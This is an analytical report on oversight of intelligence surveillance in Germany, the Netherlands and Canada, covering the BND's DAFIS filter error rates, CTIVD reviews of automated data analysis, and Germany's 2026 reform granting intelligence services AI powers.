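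The government does not seem to have answered the criticism of DAFIS in public at the time. Meister writes that while Voßhoff was waiting for the Chancellery's reply, the government drafted the 2016 law, which in his view legalised the BND's practices and extended its powers. In a statement to the Bundestag, the BfDI objected that the bill would let her inspect only the data the BND itself had entered in databases shared with foreign services. According to Kurz and colleagues, the BND usually carried on when the BfDI considered its data processing unlawful, and the BfDI later asked for the power to impose sanctions.

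### One missed communication a day

The government defended the filter before the Constitutional Court. The German text of the ruling, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 19. Mai 2020* (2020), includes figures that the abridged English translation omits. The first two rows below come from DE-CIX, as Electrospaces reports them, and the rest come from the judgment.

| Stage | Amount per day |
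|---|---|
| Connections passing through DE-CIX | 47.5 trillion |
| Connections the BND could technically copy there | 1.2 trillion |
| Protected communications that DAFIS removes | No figure |
| Communications whose content the BND selects by search term, from all its sources | About 270,000 |
| Communications or reports that staff pass on | About 260 |
| Protected communications that staff notice after filtering | About 1 |

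The figure of 1.2 trillion is a capacity, and the exchange's managers did not know how much the BND took. Eco, the internet industry association, put the capacity at about 5% of the exchange's traffic, twice the share that DE-CIX's figures imply.

One missed communication a day is weak evidence for the government's argument that DAFIS rarely failed. Staff see only what the search terms have selected, and the BND checks those terms for German connections before using them, so Germans should account for a smaller share of the 270,000 communications than of the rest of the traffic.

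Staff also have to recognise when a communication involves a German. If they spent a minute on each of the 270,000 communications, the work would take 4,500 hours a day and require more than 560 people working eight-hour shifts. They probably discard many after a glance, and a German speaking English about a delivery would be easy to miss. The 270,000 also excludes metadata, of which the BND stores far more.

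The government had said that it could match IP addresses to the right country with 98% certainty, but the Court did not accept this figure as a measure of the filter's accuracy. It recorded that the two sides disagreed about the reliability of the filter, DAFIS, and that its overall error rate was unknown. Matching addresses to countries is different from identifying Germans' communications. Placing a Syrian address in Lebanon counts as an error but harms no German, and correctly placing an address in Syria does not protect a German who is using it there.

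### What the Court required

An imperfect filter can meet the Court's standard. The BND must use automated filters, as far as technically possible, to keep its staff from learning of protected communications. It must separate this data by every available means and delete it without trace before anyone analyses the rest. It must also keep developing its methods as science and technology advance.

If some protected communications get past the filters, the BND may still use the rest of the data. When staff find a protected communication, they must delete it immediately. The law may make an exception if the communication itself points to an immediate and specific danger, for example to someone's life. The BND's internal manual already allowed exceptions, but the Court wanted them in legislation and under court-like oversight. The government knew of only one case in which the BND had kept such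 a communication with the G10 Commission's approval.

The Court's position is more lenient than Voßhoff's assessment, which treated the processing of any protected communication as unlawful. It is also more realistic, since a ban on every error would amount to a ban on tapping cables. But it makes measuring the errors more important, because nobody can tell whether the BND is filtering as well as is technically possible, or whether its methods are improving, without some idea of how much the filter misses.

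### The rules since 2021 and who checks them

The German government drafted the 2021 law in response to the judgment (Bundesregierung, 2020). Section 19 keeps the ban on collecting protected communications under the BND's foreign surveillance powers. It repeats the duties to filter out these communications as far as technically possible, to delete the filtered data automatically and to delete any protected communications found later immediately, with an exception for serious dangers. The BND must keep its filtering methods up to the state of the art.

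Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2020), the think tank now called interface, criticised the bill's provisions on filters and called for a "state of science and technology" standard instead. This is a higher standard in German law because it includes research not yet in general use. The think tank also warned against giving the BND an incentive to use protected traffic. An exception for dangers can create that incentive, because a protected communication that the filters miss may turn out to be useful. The law doesn't set a maximum error rate for the filters or require the BND to publish their error rate.

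The Article 10 Act, which covers communications between Germany and other countries, needed a similar rule for purely domestic traffic. In October 2024 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2024) imposed a temporary one, valid until 31 December 2026 at the latest. It requires automated filtering as far as technically possible and the immediate deletion of any domestic traffic the filter misses.

The Independent Control Council's inspectors have the main responsibility for checking DAFIS, because the Council's approval of a surveillance measure is weak evidence of how well the filter works. The BfDI can also inspect the filter until the 2026 reform ends the BfDI's role. The Council does not appear to have published any test of the filter's accuracy.

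Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, regretted that the draft of July 2026 removed the BfDI, because the new arrangement would lack technical expertise. The draft also allowed the BND to pass unfiltered raw data to the German armed forces and foreign services, and he doubted that this was constitutional. Even an excellent filter cannot protect people whose data the BND hands over before filtering it.

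### How a small error rate becomes a large number

If one billion items are screened in a day and 1% of them, or 10 million, are protected, a filter that catches 99% of the protected items will miss 100,000 of them.

If the filters missed 100,000 protected communications a day, most would match no search term, so the BND would delete their content. If one in 10,000 matched, it would keep the content of ten a day. But it could store the metadata of all 100,000, which would add up to 18 million records over 180 days.

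The result depends as much on the cable as on the filter:

| Protected share of one billion items | Missed if the filter catches 90% | Missed if it catches 99% | Missed if it catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A satellite link in Central Asia might resemble the top row, while a cable in Frankfurt might resemble the bottom row or be worse. A filter that performs acceptably on the satellite link could therefore let through a hundred times as many protected items on the Frankfurt cable.

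The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure. A filter that removed nothing would classify 99% of the items correctly, because 99% of them are foreign, but it would miss all 10 million protected items. A filter that caught 99% of the protected items and wrongly removed 1% of the foreign ones would also be 99% accurate, but it would miss only 100,000 protected items.

This makes the published estimates hard to interpret. Kurz and colleagues cite an industry estimate that DAFIS filters 98.5% to 99% of traffic correctly. They calculate that at 99% accuracy, the filter would misclassify five billion of the roughly 500 billion connections made each day at DE-CIX in 2016.

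That number is probably much too high as a count of intrusions. It covers the whole exchange, but the BND could process only about 5% of the traffic, which would lower the total to 250 million. It also includes foreign connections that the filter wrongly removes, and opening a single web page can create dozens of connections. Even so, the estimate shows that a filter's high accuracy rate doesn't prove that few people are affected.

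### What an overseer would need

The miss rate is the number of protected items that get through the filter divided by the number that entered it. An overseer therefore has to know something about both the traffic that DAFIS let through and the traffic it removed.

An overseer can test a filter directly by taking a random sample of what passed and having people label each item as protected or not. This takes a lot of work because, in the example above, only about one in 9,900 of the items that pass is protected, assuming the filter removes no foreign items by mistake. A sample of 10,000 would have a 36% chance of containing none. The overseer would need about 30,000 items to be 95% sure of finding at least one, and close to a million to find a hundred.

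Labelling is also intrusive, because somebody has to read strangers' messages and may still not learn their nationality. An overseer could do part of the work without opening any messages, by comparing the BND's location database with German internet providers' records of which address blocks they use in Germany.

The traffic that DAFIS removes poses a different problem because the BND has to delete it at once. This is right for the people concerned, but it destroys the evidence of what the filter removed by mistake. The system could record how many items it removes and the reason for each, without keeping the items themselves. To find out how many were actually foreign, the overseer would have to examine a small sample before deletion, and the law would need to allow that clearly.

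Test data can fill some of the gaps. Volunteers could send messages over a monitored route using a German connection, a foreign SIM card, a Gmail account, a public hotspot and a virtual private network. The overseer would know which messages were protected and could see which of those DAFIS missed.

The measured miss rate depends on which connections are tested. Suppose 95% of protected traffic comes from ordinary German connections, and the filter misses 0.1% of it. The other 5% comes from people whose connections look foreign, and the filter misses 60% of that. The overall miss rate is then about 3.1%, or roughly 310,000 of 10 million items. An overseer who tested only ordinary connections would report a rate of 0.1% and overlook almost all of the missed items.

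Inspectors could use logs to check whether the filters' performance changes after an update or on a new cable, and whether staff add an identifier to the list after manually identifying a German. An expert statement to the Bundestag in 2021 argued that log data could considerably strengthen internal controls and independent oversight. At Bad Aibling, the inspectors had no usable logs for VERAS 6, so they could not follow up on their findings.

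The overseer also needs the filter's rules, which would show how old the location database is and what DAFIS does when a German domain appears with a foreign IP address. Removing a communication on one German signal protects more Germans than requiring two, but it also discards more foreign traffic. The BND's choice between these rules could affect the miss rate more than any improvement in the technology, and an inspector who sees only the filter's results might not know that the BND had made it.

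## Approving and reviewing automated analysis in Canada and the Netherlands

Once an intelligence service has lawful access to a dataset, an analyst can look up one phone number or have software compare everyone in the file. Permission to keep a dataset often covers both of these very different uses. Dutch law therefore sets conditions for the analysis itself, and Canadian law distinguishes specific searches from more complex analysis.

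The CTIVD has reviewed automated analysis by the Dutch services since 2018. It has mostly checked whether staff had the permission they needed and whether anyone could reconstruct what they had done. It has done much less to test whether the analyses gave correct results.

### One general power and one stricter rule

The 2017 intelligence act was the first Dutch law to regulate automated data analysis, although the services had long relied on such analysis in their daily work. CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage IV* (2020), the last of four progress reports on the act, distinguishes a general power from a stricter rule.

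The general power, in Article 60, covers everything from looking up a name to profiling, in which software searches for people who match a set of characteristics. The services can use it without a minister's permission or review by the TIB. They must have a specific purpose, and must first consider whether the analysis is necessary and whether its value justifies the intrusion.

The stricter rule, in Article 50, applies when the services analyse metadata from bulk interception to identify people or organisations. The minister must give permission, and the TIB must find that permission lawful before the analysis can begin.

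| What the service wants to do | Approval needed beforehand | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Select content from bulk interception | Minister and TIB | Three months |
| Analyse metadata from bulk interception to identify people or organisations | Minister and TIB | Up to one year |
| Analyse other data, including stored bulk datasets | None | Not applicable |

Suppose the AIVD knows three members of a smuggling network and wants to use software to find anyone who regularly calls all three. If the call records come from bulk interception, the AIVD needs approval from the minister and the TIB for the analysis. If it got similar records by hacking a foreign telecoms company, the TIB would have reviewed the hack, but nobody outside the service would have to approve the analysis. If it bought the records, the TIB would have had no role, but the minister would still have set an access regime.

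The act adds safeguards for metadata from only one source, which is hard to justify from the point of view of the people in the records. The CTIVD pointed out that European courts regard mapping people's contacts, movements and internet history from metadata as a serious intrusion, wherever the metadata come from.

The services and their ministers also disagreed with the two oversight bodies about whether the rules could treat simple and complex analysis differently. In a joint letter of November 2018, the TIB and the CTIVD argued that complexity should not decide which safeguards apply, because several simple lookups can together reveal a great deal about a person. This is a good point, but their approach leaves the services with the same general conditions for a name search and a profiling model. Staff who do many lookups a day cannot deliberate over each one as they would over a new model,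 so they need more specific instructions than the act provides.

### Human decisions and the quality of algorithms

The act prohibits the services from taking measures against a person based solely on an automated analysis. An employee has to consider the result first, but does not necessarily have to understand how the software reached it. An employee who copies the result into a report without questioning it may comply with the ban but add very little protection.

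Article 24 sets out a separate duty of care for the quality of the analysis, including the algorithms and models. According to the CTIVD, the services must check these continuously, from development to everyday use, and adjust a model when its results are poor.

This duty matters because an analysis can have every necessary permission and still perform poorly. A profile meant to find people travelling to join an armed group might recognise nine out of ten of them and wrongly flag one in 1,000 other passengers. In a file of 5 million passengers that includes 20 such travellers, it would flag 18 of them and about 5,000 other people. An overseer who checked only the permission would miss this problem. To find it, the overseer would need to know how many of the flagged people turned out to be of interest, and the service would need to have kept track.

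### What the Temporary Act changed

The Temporary Act, in force since July 2024, changed how the TIB and the CTIVD divide their work. For investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, it moved part of the control from the TIB's prior review to the CTIVD's supervision during an operation. It also introduced a binding prior check on the real-time interception of traffic and location data, and gave the CTIVD binding power over the extended use of certain bulk datasets.

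By June 2026 the CTIVD had not used that last power. This may mean that the extensions were well founded, since the CTIVD found the services' reasons for needing the datasets convincing. The power concerns whether a service may go on using a dataset, and the remedy is to destroy the data. It is therefore poorly suited to cases where the CTIVD thinks a dataset is useful but a particular way of analysing it is careless.

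### What the progress reports could test

In its first progress report, in December 2018, the CTIVD concluded that analysis under Article 50 lacked adequate safeguards at every stage, and rated the risk of unlawful conduct as high. That autumn its technical staff had asked for the logs of a search tool, a tool for analysing networks of contacts, and a tool for writing database queries. They could not tell from the logs whether the analyses had been lawful.

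The second report, in June 2019, lowered the risk for Article 50 to medium because the services had moved closer to the oversight bodies' reading of the law. But the CTIVD now also examined the policies and instructions for the much broader Article 60, and rated the risk there high. The services had not properly defined automated data analysis, and they had no uniform way of checking whether their techniques worked.

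For *Voortgangsrapportage III* (2019), CTIVD's technical staff took a second sample. They examined six applications on the AIVD's network, two of which they had seen before, and one MIVD application. They wanted to know what kind of analysis the services had done, whether it included metadata from bulk interception, and whether an approved request covered it.

The network tool now recorded which sources a result came from, but still not which data the analyst had included in the search. The query tool had not changed, and in a few cases it had recorded only part of a query. Two of the newly examined applications let employees run almost any kind of analysis on any dataset they could access, and recorded nothing. The AIVD also had no complete list of who could use them.

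The CTIVD found that a few AIVD and MIVD employees had unlawfully used a network tool on metadata from bulk interception without an approved request. The AIVD began its own investigation. The CTIVD could detect these breaches only in the one application that had kept usable records. The other two had kept none, so the few cases it identified are a poor guide to how often this happened.

The TIB's decisions help to explain the breach. By November 2019 it had judged every Article 50 request from the AIVD unlawful, while the MIVD had obtained permission for analysis to support military operations. The services wanted to make broad requests to avoid applying again for each new analysis, but the TIB needed enough detail to judge them, including the investigation, purpose, types of analysis and datasets involved. The CTIVD accepted that one request could cover several analyses over a year, and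 expected the required level of detail to become clear in practice.

The AIVD's difficulty was partly real, because analysts often do not know which comparison will help until they have seen the results of the previous one. But the TIB cannot assess what it is approving if a request leaves the type of analysis open. The services could reasonably describe a category of analysis, such as finding numbers in contact with known suspects, and apply again if they wanted to do something different.

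The fourth report, in August 2020, described new policies, a detailed study of the risks and two project leaders responsible for improvements. Most of the instructions for staff were still missing. The CTIVD had begun checking a sample of analyses under Article 60, but could not finish because of the coronavirus pandemic. It provisionally concluded that automated analysis could not be properly reviewed, because the services lacked effective internal checks and uniform working methods.

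The CTIVD still lowered the risk for Article 60 from high to medium, probably because of the new policies, which were an improvement. But the rating is weak evidence about the analyses themselves, because the CTIVD concluded in the same report that it could not properly test them.

The CTIVD partly blamed the way the Netherlands had introduced the act. There was no transitional period and no extra money to implement it, and nobody had worked out what it would mean for the services' systems. The services then concentrated on Article 50 and turned much later to Article 60, the broader power, which covers most of their analysis and needs no outside approval.

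None of the four reports includes a test of whether a particular algorithm produced accurate results. The technical staff had planned to look at algorithms and models, but the samples dealt with the more basic problem of finding out who had analysed what. This was a sensible place to start, because an inspector who can't reconstruct an analysis can't test its accuracy.

### Tools that search hundreds of sources

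The CTIVD next reviewed the software that the two services buy or build to search open sources. *Automated OSINT* (2021) examines the tools they used between July 2020 and March 2021. OSINT stands for open-source intelligence. One search with such a tool can cover hundreds of sources and show the connections between the results.

The sources include news articles and public social media pages, but also leaked user data and the locations that phone apps share when they show advertisements. Some vendors combine leaks into one searchable collection of billions of records. CTIVD's *Summary of Report Automated OSINT* describes the practice as "a more serious violation of privacy than was anticipated" when the Netherlands drafted the 2017 act.

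The MIVD used the tools routinely. The AIVD was mostly still testing them, and had used one tool in operations only twice, though its data analysts had used another several times. Before adopting the tools, both services had considered how useful they would be and whether they might expose an operation or endanger staff, but not how much they would intrude on the privacy of the people in the data. The CTIVD concluded that the services did not understand the tools or their sources well enough to comply with the law.

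This affected when staff asked for permission. They need it for "systematic" research, meaning research expected to give a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of somebody's private life. The AIVD's policy was that one search for a target's name was never systematic. That would be reasonable for an ordinary search engine, but one search in these tools can return a person's social media accounts, leaked details and past locations. The MIVD had exempted "business information" about fighters, such as their methods and working contacts. The CTIVD found no legal basis for this exemption, and the MIVD removed it during the review.

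Some of the rules on bulk datasets also do not apply when the services use these tools. CTIVD's *Bijlage I Toetsingskader bij het toezichtsrapport Automated OSINT* (2021) explains that the services do not collect the whole dataset when they search it through a vendor. If the AIVD buys a leaked file of 50 million people, it has to propose an access regime and review periodically whether to keep the file. If it searches the same file on a vendor's system, different safeguards may apply, even though an employee can look up the same people. Leaving the data with the vendor means that the service holds less data, but also that it has less control over where the data came from and whether they are correct.

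The CTIVD found that both services respected the ban on automated decisions. An employee wrote a report on the search results, and the services could take measures against a person only on the basis of that report, usually together with other information. Employees named the underlying sources and compared doubtful results with another tool or database. The finding covers policy and working methods, but the CTIVD did not examine how staff had used the tools in actual cases, so it could not establish how often they rejected a result or noticed a mistake.

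The CTIVD limited its review after early enquiries showed that the services had paid little attention to the data rules when they acquired the tools. The services also did not always record searches that produced no results, which made it difficult to check whether staff had asked for permission when they should have. The CTIVD wanted clearer legislation on the tools and their sources, and offered to work out temporary standards with the services in the meantime.

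### Lookups in the 2026 review

In its June 2026 review of bulk datasets, the CTIVD found no sign that the services had used improper algorithms. It also found nothing irregular in how staff had used the datasets it selected for closer study.

This is reassuring about those datasets but only weak evidence about automated analysis in general. The selected datasets contained identifying data, which staff used for lookups. A lookup that matches a phone number to a name is unlikely to produce unfair results or false patterns. The CTIVD mentions more complex uses, such as searching passenger data for unknown threats, but it based its conclusion about algorithms on the lookups.

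The review also left out data from bulk interception, to which the stricter rule on metadata applies. The CTIVD based its conclusion partly on logs, which it considered inadequate to establish whether each employee had been authorised to see the data. Its findings therefore do not show whether the 2019 problems with network analysis still exist.

### Using bulk data to "support" the work

The same review did find unlawful use of bulk datasets in a less visible part of the services. Some departments used them to "support" intelligence work, for example to improve models or applications, or to help colleagues use their investigative powers. These departments did not apply the rules on bulk datasets, including the legal limits on keeping the data and the duty to reduce it. Nobody set an access regime for the data.

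The services argued that separating this work from intelligence investigations meant that few staff could see the data. The CTIVD accepted that this was a reasonable way to limit the intrusion in practice. But the CTIVD held the practice unlawful because the law makes no exception for supporting work. It also doubted whether "supporting work" was always the right category, since using data to help exercise an investigative power could count as ordinary intelligence work.

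The interior and defence ministers replied on 1 July (Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Defensie, 2026). They agreed that the policy had no legal basis, but described the datasets as mostly technical, with very little personal data. They listed data needed for investigative powers, test data, data for enriching other information, and data for technical and cryptological research. Under the services' policy, a dataset could stay outside the bulk rules only if the intrusion was minor and intelligence teams did not receive it in bulk. If the services later made it available for investigations, the normal rules would apply.

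There are good reasons to treat some of this work differently. An engineer checking whether a program can read a damaged file doesn't need to know anything about the people in it, so requiring the same procedure as for an investigation could take time without protecting anybody much. But the services themselves decided which datasets were harmless enough to exempt, and they did so without the assessment for an access regime, which normally establishes how much a dataset reveals.

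It is also doubtful that improving a model counts as mere support. If a department uses personal data to adjust software that analysts later use in investigations, the data can affect which people the software flags, even if the engineers never look at an individual record and the intelligence teams never receive the dataset. Separating the engineers from the intelligence teams limits who can read the records but does little to reduce this effect.

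The Dutch ministers of the Interior and Defence accepted the recommendation to make the practice lawful. They intend to consider the permitted purposes, retention periods and separation of staff when they revise the 2017 act. The services want to discuss with the CTIVD what to do until then. The ministers did not promise that, in the meantime, the departments would stop using the datasets or apply the existing rules. Since the practice is unlawful under the current act, applying those rules until Parliament changes them would be the more convincing interim solution.

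The ministers rejected the CTIVD's proposed framework for deciding when to assess bulk datasets together. They said the current regulation requires each dataset to be assessed separately. They feared that assessing datasets jointly would move even harmless ones into stricter access regimes, because the services could in principle combine them with everything else they hold.

The CTIVD had asked only for a way to recognise which combinations need assessment. That objection would be strong if it had asked for every possible combination to be assessed. A team could assess a planned match between two datasets without changing the access rules for everyone who uses either one. Currently, an analyst with access to both can combine them under Article 60 without approval from outside the service.

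### Queries and exploitation in Canada

Canadian law distinguishes between querying a dataset and exploiting it. CSIS queries a foreign dataset of phone records when it looks up a suspect's number. Having software search the records for groups of numbers that behave like a known network is exploitation, because looking up a particular person would not reveal those groups.

Once CSIS has permission to keep a foreign or Canadian dataset, only its designated employees may query or exploit the dataset for investigations, and only as far as is strictly necessary. They do not need a new decision from the Intelligence Commissioner or the Federal Court for each analysis.

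The distinction between the two therefore has less effect than their separate definitions suggest, and since the 2024 amendments it has had none in emergencies. In ordinary cases, the commissioner decides whether a foreign dataset is likely to assist CSIS but does not examine the analyses that staff will later run on it. A dataset that CSIS wants mainly for looking up names could later be used for a much more intrusive search for patterns.

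The regime relies on records to control what happens next. CSIS must record why it collected and kept a dataset, how it exploited the data, which results it retained and the legal power it used to retain them. It must also randomly check whether staff followed the rules and give NSIRA the reports. Reviewers can use such records to reconstruct an analysis, which the Dutch overseers could not always do. The records are less useful for judging whether a pattern was meaningful, unless CSIS also records what became of the people the pattern pointed to.

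NSIRA reviewed a new technical capability that CSIS had used before it met all the requirements. The Dutch services also started using their open-source tools too early.

If NSIRA suspects that CSIS queried or exploited a dataset unlawfully, it can bring the matter before the Federal Court through the director of CSIS. The court can then make a binding decision on the analysis itself, even when CSIS was entitled to keep the data.

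The route may not help, however, when CSIS treats the data as ordinary investigative information. CSIS analysed the dataset on thousands of Canadians under section 12, so in its view it was not exploiting a dataset. NSIRA disagreed, but a power that applies to datasets is harder to use when the two bodies dispute whether the data counts as one.

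## Germany's 2026 rules for AI in intelligence analysis

Dutch and Canadian law both define automated analysis and attach some conditions to it. German law regulated the BND's data collection in great detail but covered much less of how the BND could then process the data with software. The reform the Bundestag passed on 13 November 2026 gives the BND and the BfV new powers to use AI.

Most of the detailed legal criticism concerns the draft the government circulated in July 2026. The Bundestag later passed an amended bill, so the adopted law may not contain every rule in that draft.

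### Analysis without rules of its own

Both services had moved towards automated analysis before the reform. The BND already analysed its metadata mainly by computer. The July draft's explanatory notes mention several times that the BND buys data, and Schantz concluded that this was normal practice for the service. Companies collect much of the data on this market for advertising, and it can include people's locations and online activity. Schantz found no specific rule for such purchases in either existing law or the draft.

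The BfV has reportedly licensed ChapsVision's analysis program ArgonOS, which competes with software from the American firm Palantir. Franziska Görlitz objected in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) that no law provided for running or even testing such a tool. She wrote the opinion for the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings constitutional complaints against surveillance laws.

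Before the reform, the think tank interface had described the same gap and urged the legislature to address it in the new law. It argued that automated methods can affect a very large number of people at once and are prone to bias, manipulation and other errors. The people affected can hardly defend themselves because they often don't know how a service analyses their data.

In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled that the police need special permission to analyse data they already hold lawfully, rejecting an argument that an intelligence service could also make.

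### The 2023 ruling on police software

The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to link and analyse their separate databases. On 16 February 2023 the Court held that such analysis can intrude on people's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because it can produce knowledge that none of the databases contained.

The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. When police are investigating a series of explosions at cash machines, for example, checking whether a suspect's car appears in earlier theft files is a fairly limited search. Using software to combine every file the police hold and rank people by how likely they are to be involved is more intrusive, because it may single out someone who only witnessed a burglary years ago.

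For the more serious kind of analysis, the Court required at least a "concretised danger" to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. The police need facts that point to a particular kind of event in the foreseeable future, but they do not need to know exactly when or where it will happen. A general sense that a scene is dangerous is not enough. The Court was especially concerned about self-learning systems, whose results can become hard for people to trace. According to Görlitz, the Court ruled out police use of AI before a danger is this specific.

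It is disputed how far this standard applies to intelligence services, which exist largely to work at that earlier stage. Görlitz argued that most of it carries over, and doubted that the BfV could use such far-reaching analysis without a more specific danger. Schantz was more cautious, because he saw signs in the Court's case law that it would accept a different threshold for intelligence work. But he also noted that, in its earlier ruling on a shared counter-terrorism database, the Court had required an event that was at least specific in kind and foreseeable, even though the analysis in that case was much less intrusive.

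The main reason for treating the services more leniently is that they have traditionally only gathered information. If the BfV wrongly suspected someone, the police still had to decide, under stricter rules, whether to act. According to both opinions, this reason is weaker once the services can act themselves. The adopted law lets them do so. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists secretly entering homes, blocking data streams and disabling servers among the new powers. *Nachrichtendienst-Reform* (2026), a news explainer, also lists making weapons unusable.

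Schantz's more cautious reading of the case law seems right, because the Court has not yet decided the question for AI in intelligence work. A foreign intelligence service looking for early signs of a coup cannot always wait for a specific event, but this is a much weaker reason for letting the BfV profile a person in Germany, where a mistake can now lead to a secret search of that person's home.

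### The deadline at the end of 2026

The timetable came from an October 2024 ruling on the BND's surveillance of communications between Germany and other countries for signs of cyberattacks. The Court accepted the purpose of this surveillance but found parts of the law unconstitutional, including the rules on separating out purely domestic traffic. It also found that oversight by the G10 Commission was not sufficiently court-like. The Court allowed the provision to stay in force until 31 December 2026 at the latest, so the BND would lose this power unless parliament replaced the provision by then.

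The Court had also rejected parts of Bavaria's and Hesse's laws on domestic intelligence in response to complaints coordinated by the GFF, and Görlitz counts those decisions among the reasons for the reform. The governing parties had promised a reform in their coalition agreement. In an answer published by the Bundestag, the government said the reform would include more effective control structures.

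The end-of-2026 deadline covered only one type of surveillance and did not oblige parliament to give the services broad AI powers. The government chose to rewrite the law for both services at once. The July draft was 707 pages long, and outside organisations had seven working days to comment on it, so Görlitz and Schantz both limited their opinions to selected points.

The bill had its first reading on 24 September. A week later, the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, wanted improvements to the bill.

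On 13 November the Bundestag adopted the amended bill by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) shows that all the votes in favour came from the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. Every AfD and Left member who voted opposed the bill, and 69 Greens abstained.

After the Bundestag adopts a bill, it goes to the Bundesrat a second time, and the federal president must sign it before it can take effect. DW expected the reform to start in early 2027. If it starts on 1 January, it will take effect immediately after the Court's deadline. Any later date would leave a gap in the BND's power to look for cyberattacks in traffic between Germany and other countries.

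### What the July draft allowed the BfV to do

Section 37 of the draft law on the BfV introduced "qualified evaluation", under which the BfV could run software across all the personal data stored in its systems, connect previously separate files and look for new information. The section expressly allowed AI.

Görlitz's main objection was to the range of data. The draft did not limit the analysis to data the BfV had collected lawfully, or exclude biometric data, photographs or intercepted communications. The software could use recordings from a bugged home or files from a hacked computer, which the BfV may collect only under much stricter conditions. An analyst could therefore use such material in an investigation that would not have justified bugging the home.

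The draft permitted this analysis only for threats that "significantly" required observation. A group automatically met this test if its members committed offences, however minor, to pursue its aims. Görlitz cited putting up stickers and tearing down posters as examples.

If members of a small protest group put political stickers on lamp posts, and the BfV's legal remit covers the group's aims, the stickers would be enough to meet the threshold. The BfV could then search all its files for people connected to the members, and might find a flatmate whose voice is on a recording from an unrelated terrorism case. The threshold would not prevent this analysis, although it would still have to be proportionate, and in practice the BfV might never run it for such a group. Görlitz wanted the draft to use the next level up, a threat that "particularly significantly" requires observation, which would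 be a straightforward improvement.

The draft prohibited discrimination and required the software to be secure, but only in general terms. It also required the BfV to carry out random checks on whether the software was working properly, and the Independent Control Council to review the analysis every two years. Görlitz welcomed both checks but considered them too weak. "Working properly" could mean little more than running without faults, and the draft did not specify what the Council should examine.

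Random checks can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the BfV runs 50 analyses a day, or about 25,000 in the two years between the Council's reviews, and 2% of them involve names transliterated from Arabic. If the software gets a fifth of those wrong, it will produce 100 false results. A random sample of 100 analyses would have a 67% chance of including none of them. A test that deliberately used such names would reveal the problem quickly, but the draft did not require one.

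### What it allowed the BND to do

The BND's draft had separate rules for running the software and retrieving its results. Section 52 allowed the BND, in very broad terms, to use AI, including self-learning systems. Section 53 set conditions for staff to retrieve the results, with stricter conditions for more revealing results.

Schantz saw some merit in this approach. Translating an intercepted message affects people less than predicting how someone will behave, so it makes sense to set different conditions for the two. But he warned that the approach could draw attention away from the processing itself, which affects everyone in the data even if nobody retrieves a result about them.

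Schantz also found the conditions too lenient. Staff could retrieve some AI analyses at the lowest threat level. The draft also allowed personality profiles, predictions about individuals and analyses of previously unsuspected people below the highest level, though he thought these might be acceptable only at that level. He compared these uses to predictive policing. The levels were also distinguished by vague terms such as "heightened potential for danger".

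The draft did not make clear which data the software could combine or whether the BND could keep the combined data permanently. It would allow the BND to process publicly accessible data without restriction, so Schantz believed it did not rule out using AI to trawl the whole internet for suspicious people.

| July 2026 draft | BfV | BND |
|---|---|---|
| Data the software may analyse | All personal data in the BfV's systems | Not clearly defined |
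| Main condition | One threshold for the analysis | Conditions for retrieving results, varying with how revealing they are |
| Checks by the service | Random checks that the software works properly | Random checks, and a legal check before use |
| Special review of AI analysis by the Council | Every two years | None |

The last row is hard to justify. The Council could still have inspected the BND's software under its general powers, but nothing would have required it to do so at any particular time. Schantz wanted people with technical expertise to test an AI system before the BND used it, because a lawyer can approve the system's purpose without noticing that its results are unreliable.

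The two drafts also differed on suppliers. Both favoured European companies, in response to the debate about Palantir, but the BND could buy from elsewhere if there was no equally suitable European product and it could not develop its own. Görlitz and Schantz agreed that a company's location is a poor indicator of its software's quality. A European subsidiary may have a foreign parent that its own government can order to hand over data, and a program written entirely in Europe can still be biased. Both wanted the source code checked, and Görlitz wanted it checked again after updates.

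### Who has to look at the result

For both services, the July draft was less strict than the Dutch ban on measures based solely on automated analysis.

For the BND, it limited the cases in which software could trigger a measure automatically, but it did not require a person to check the results in other cases. Schantz was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. He suggested a documented plausibility check, in which an employee would record why a result seemed credible. Inspectors could later compare those reasons with what turned out to be true.

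Görlitz objected to a provision in the BfV's rules under which an analysis could trigger protective measures without human involvement. Schantz found a similar problem in the BND's rules on cyber operations. He read the explanatory notes to mean that AI might decide whether an attack was taking place, whom to strike back at and what side effects to accept.

There is a reasonable case for some automation here, because an attack on a computer network can do damage before anyone reads the alert. Software that blocks suspicious traffic for a few minutes can prevent harm, and staff can easily undo a mistake. Disabling a server abroad is riskier because attackers often work through other people's machines, so the software could shut down a hospital's server that hackers had taken over. A rule could let software block traffic briefly on its own but require a human decision before it disables a server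 abroad.

### Training AI on intelligence files

Section 36 of the July draft also provided a legal basis for training AI on data that the BfV already held. It allowed the BfV to process data further for new purposes, but Görlitz found that readers could recognise training as one of those purposes only with the help of the explanatory notes.

She argued that this was not an adequate basis. The section contained some exclusions, but it did not distinguish between a newspaper article and a recording from a tapped phone, or between suspects and people who had merely called them. It also did not limit the kind of model, so the BfV could have used the data to build a system for identifying faces.

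The BfV would at least have had a provision to rely on, unlike the Dutch services, which had improved models without a legal basis. But people should be able to learn from a law what a service may do with their data, and that is difficult when a general clause needs a separate document to explain it.

The choice of training data also matters because a model can pick up patterns from the people in that data and apply them to others. Removing those people's influence from the model later is much harder than deleting a record. A better rule could have required the BfV to use invented or anonymised data unless it showed why a particular model needed real files. For the BND, Schantz found only one provision on research data, which was unclear, and no explanation of which data would be used to train its models.

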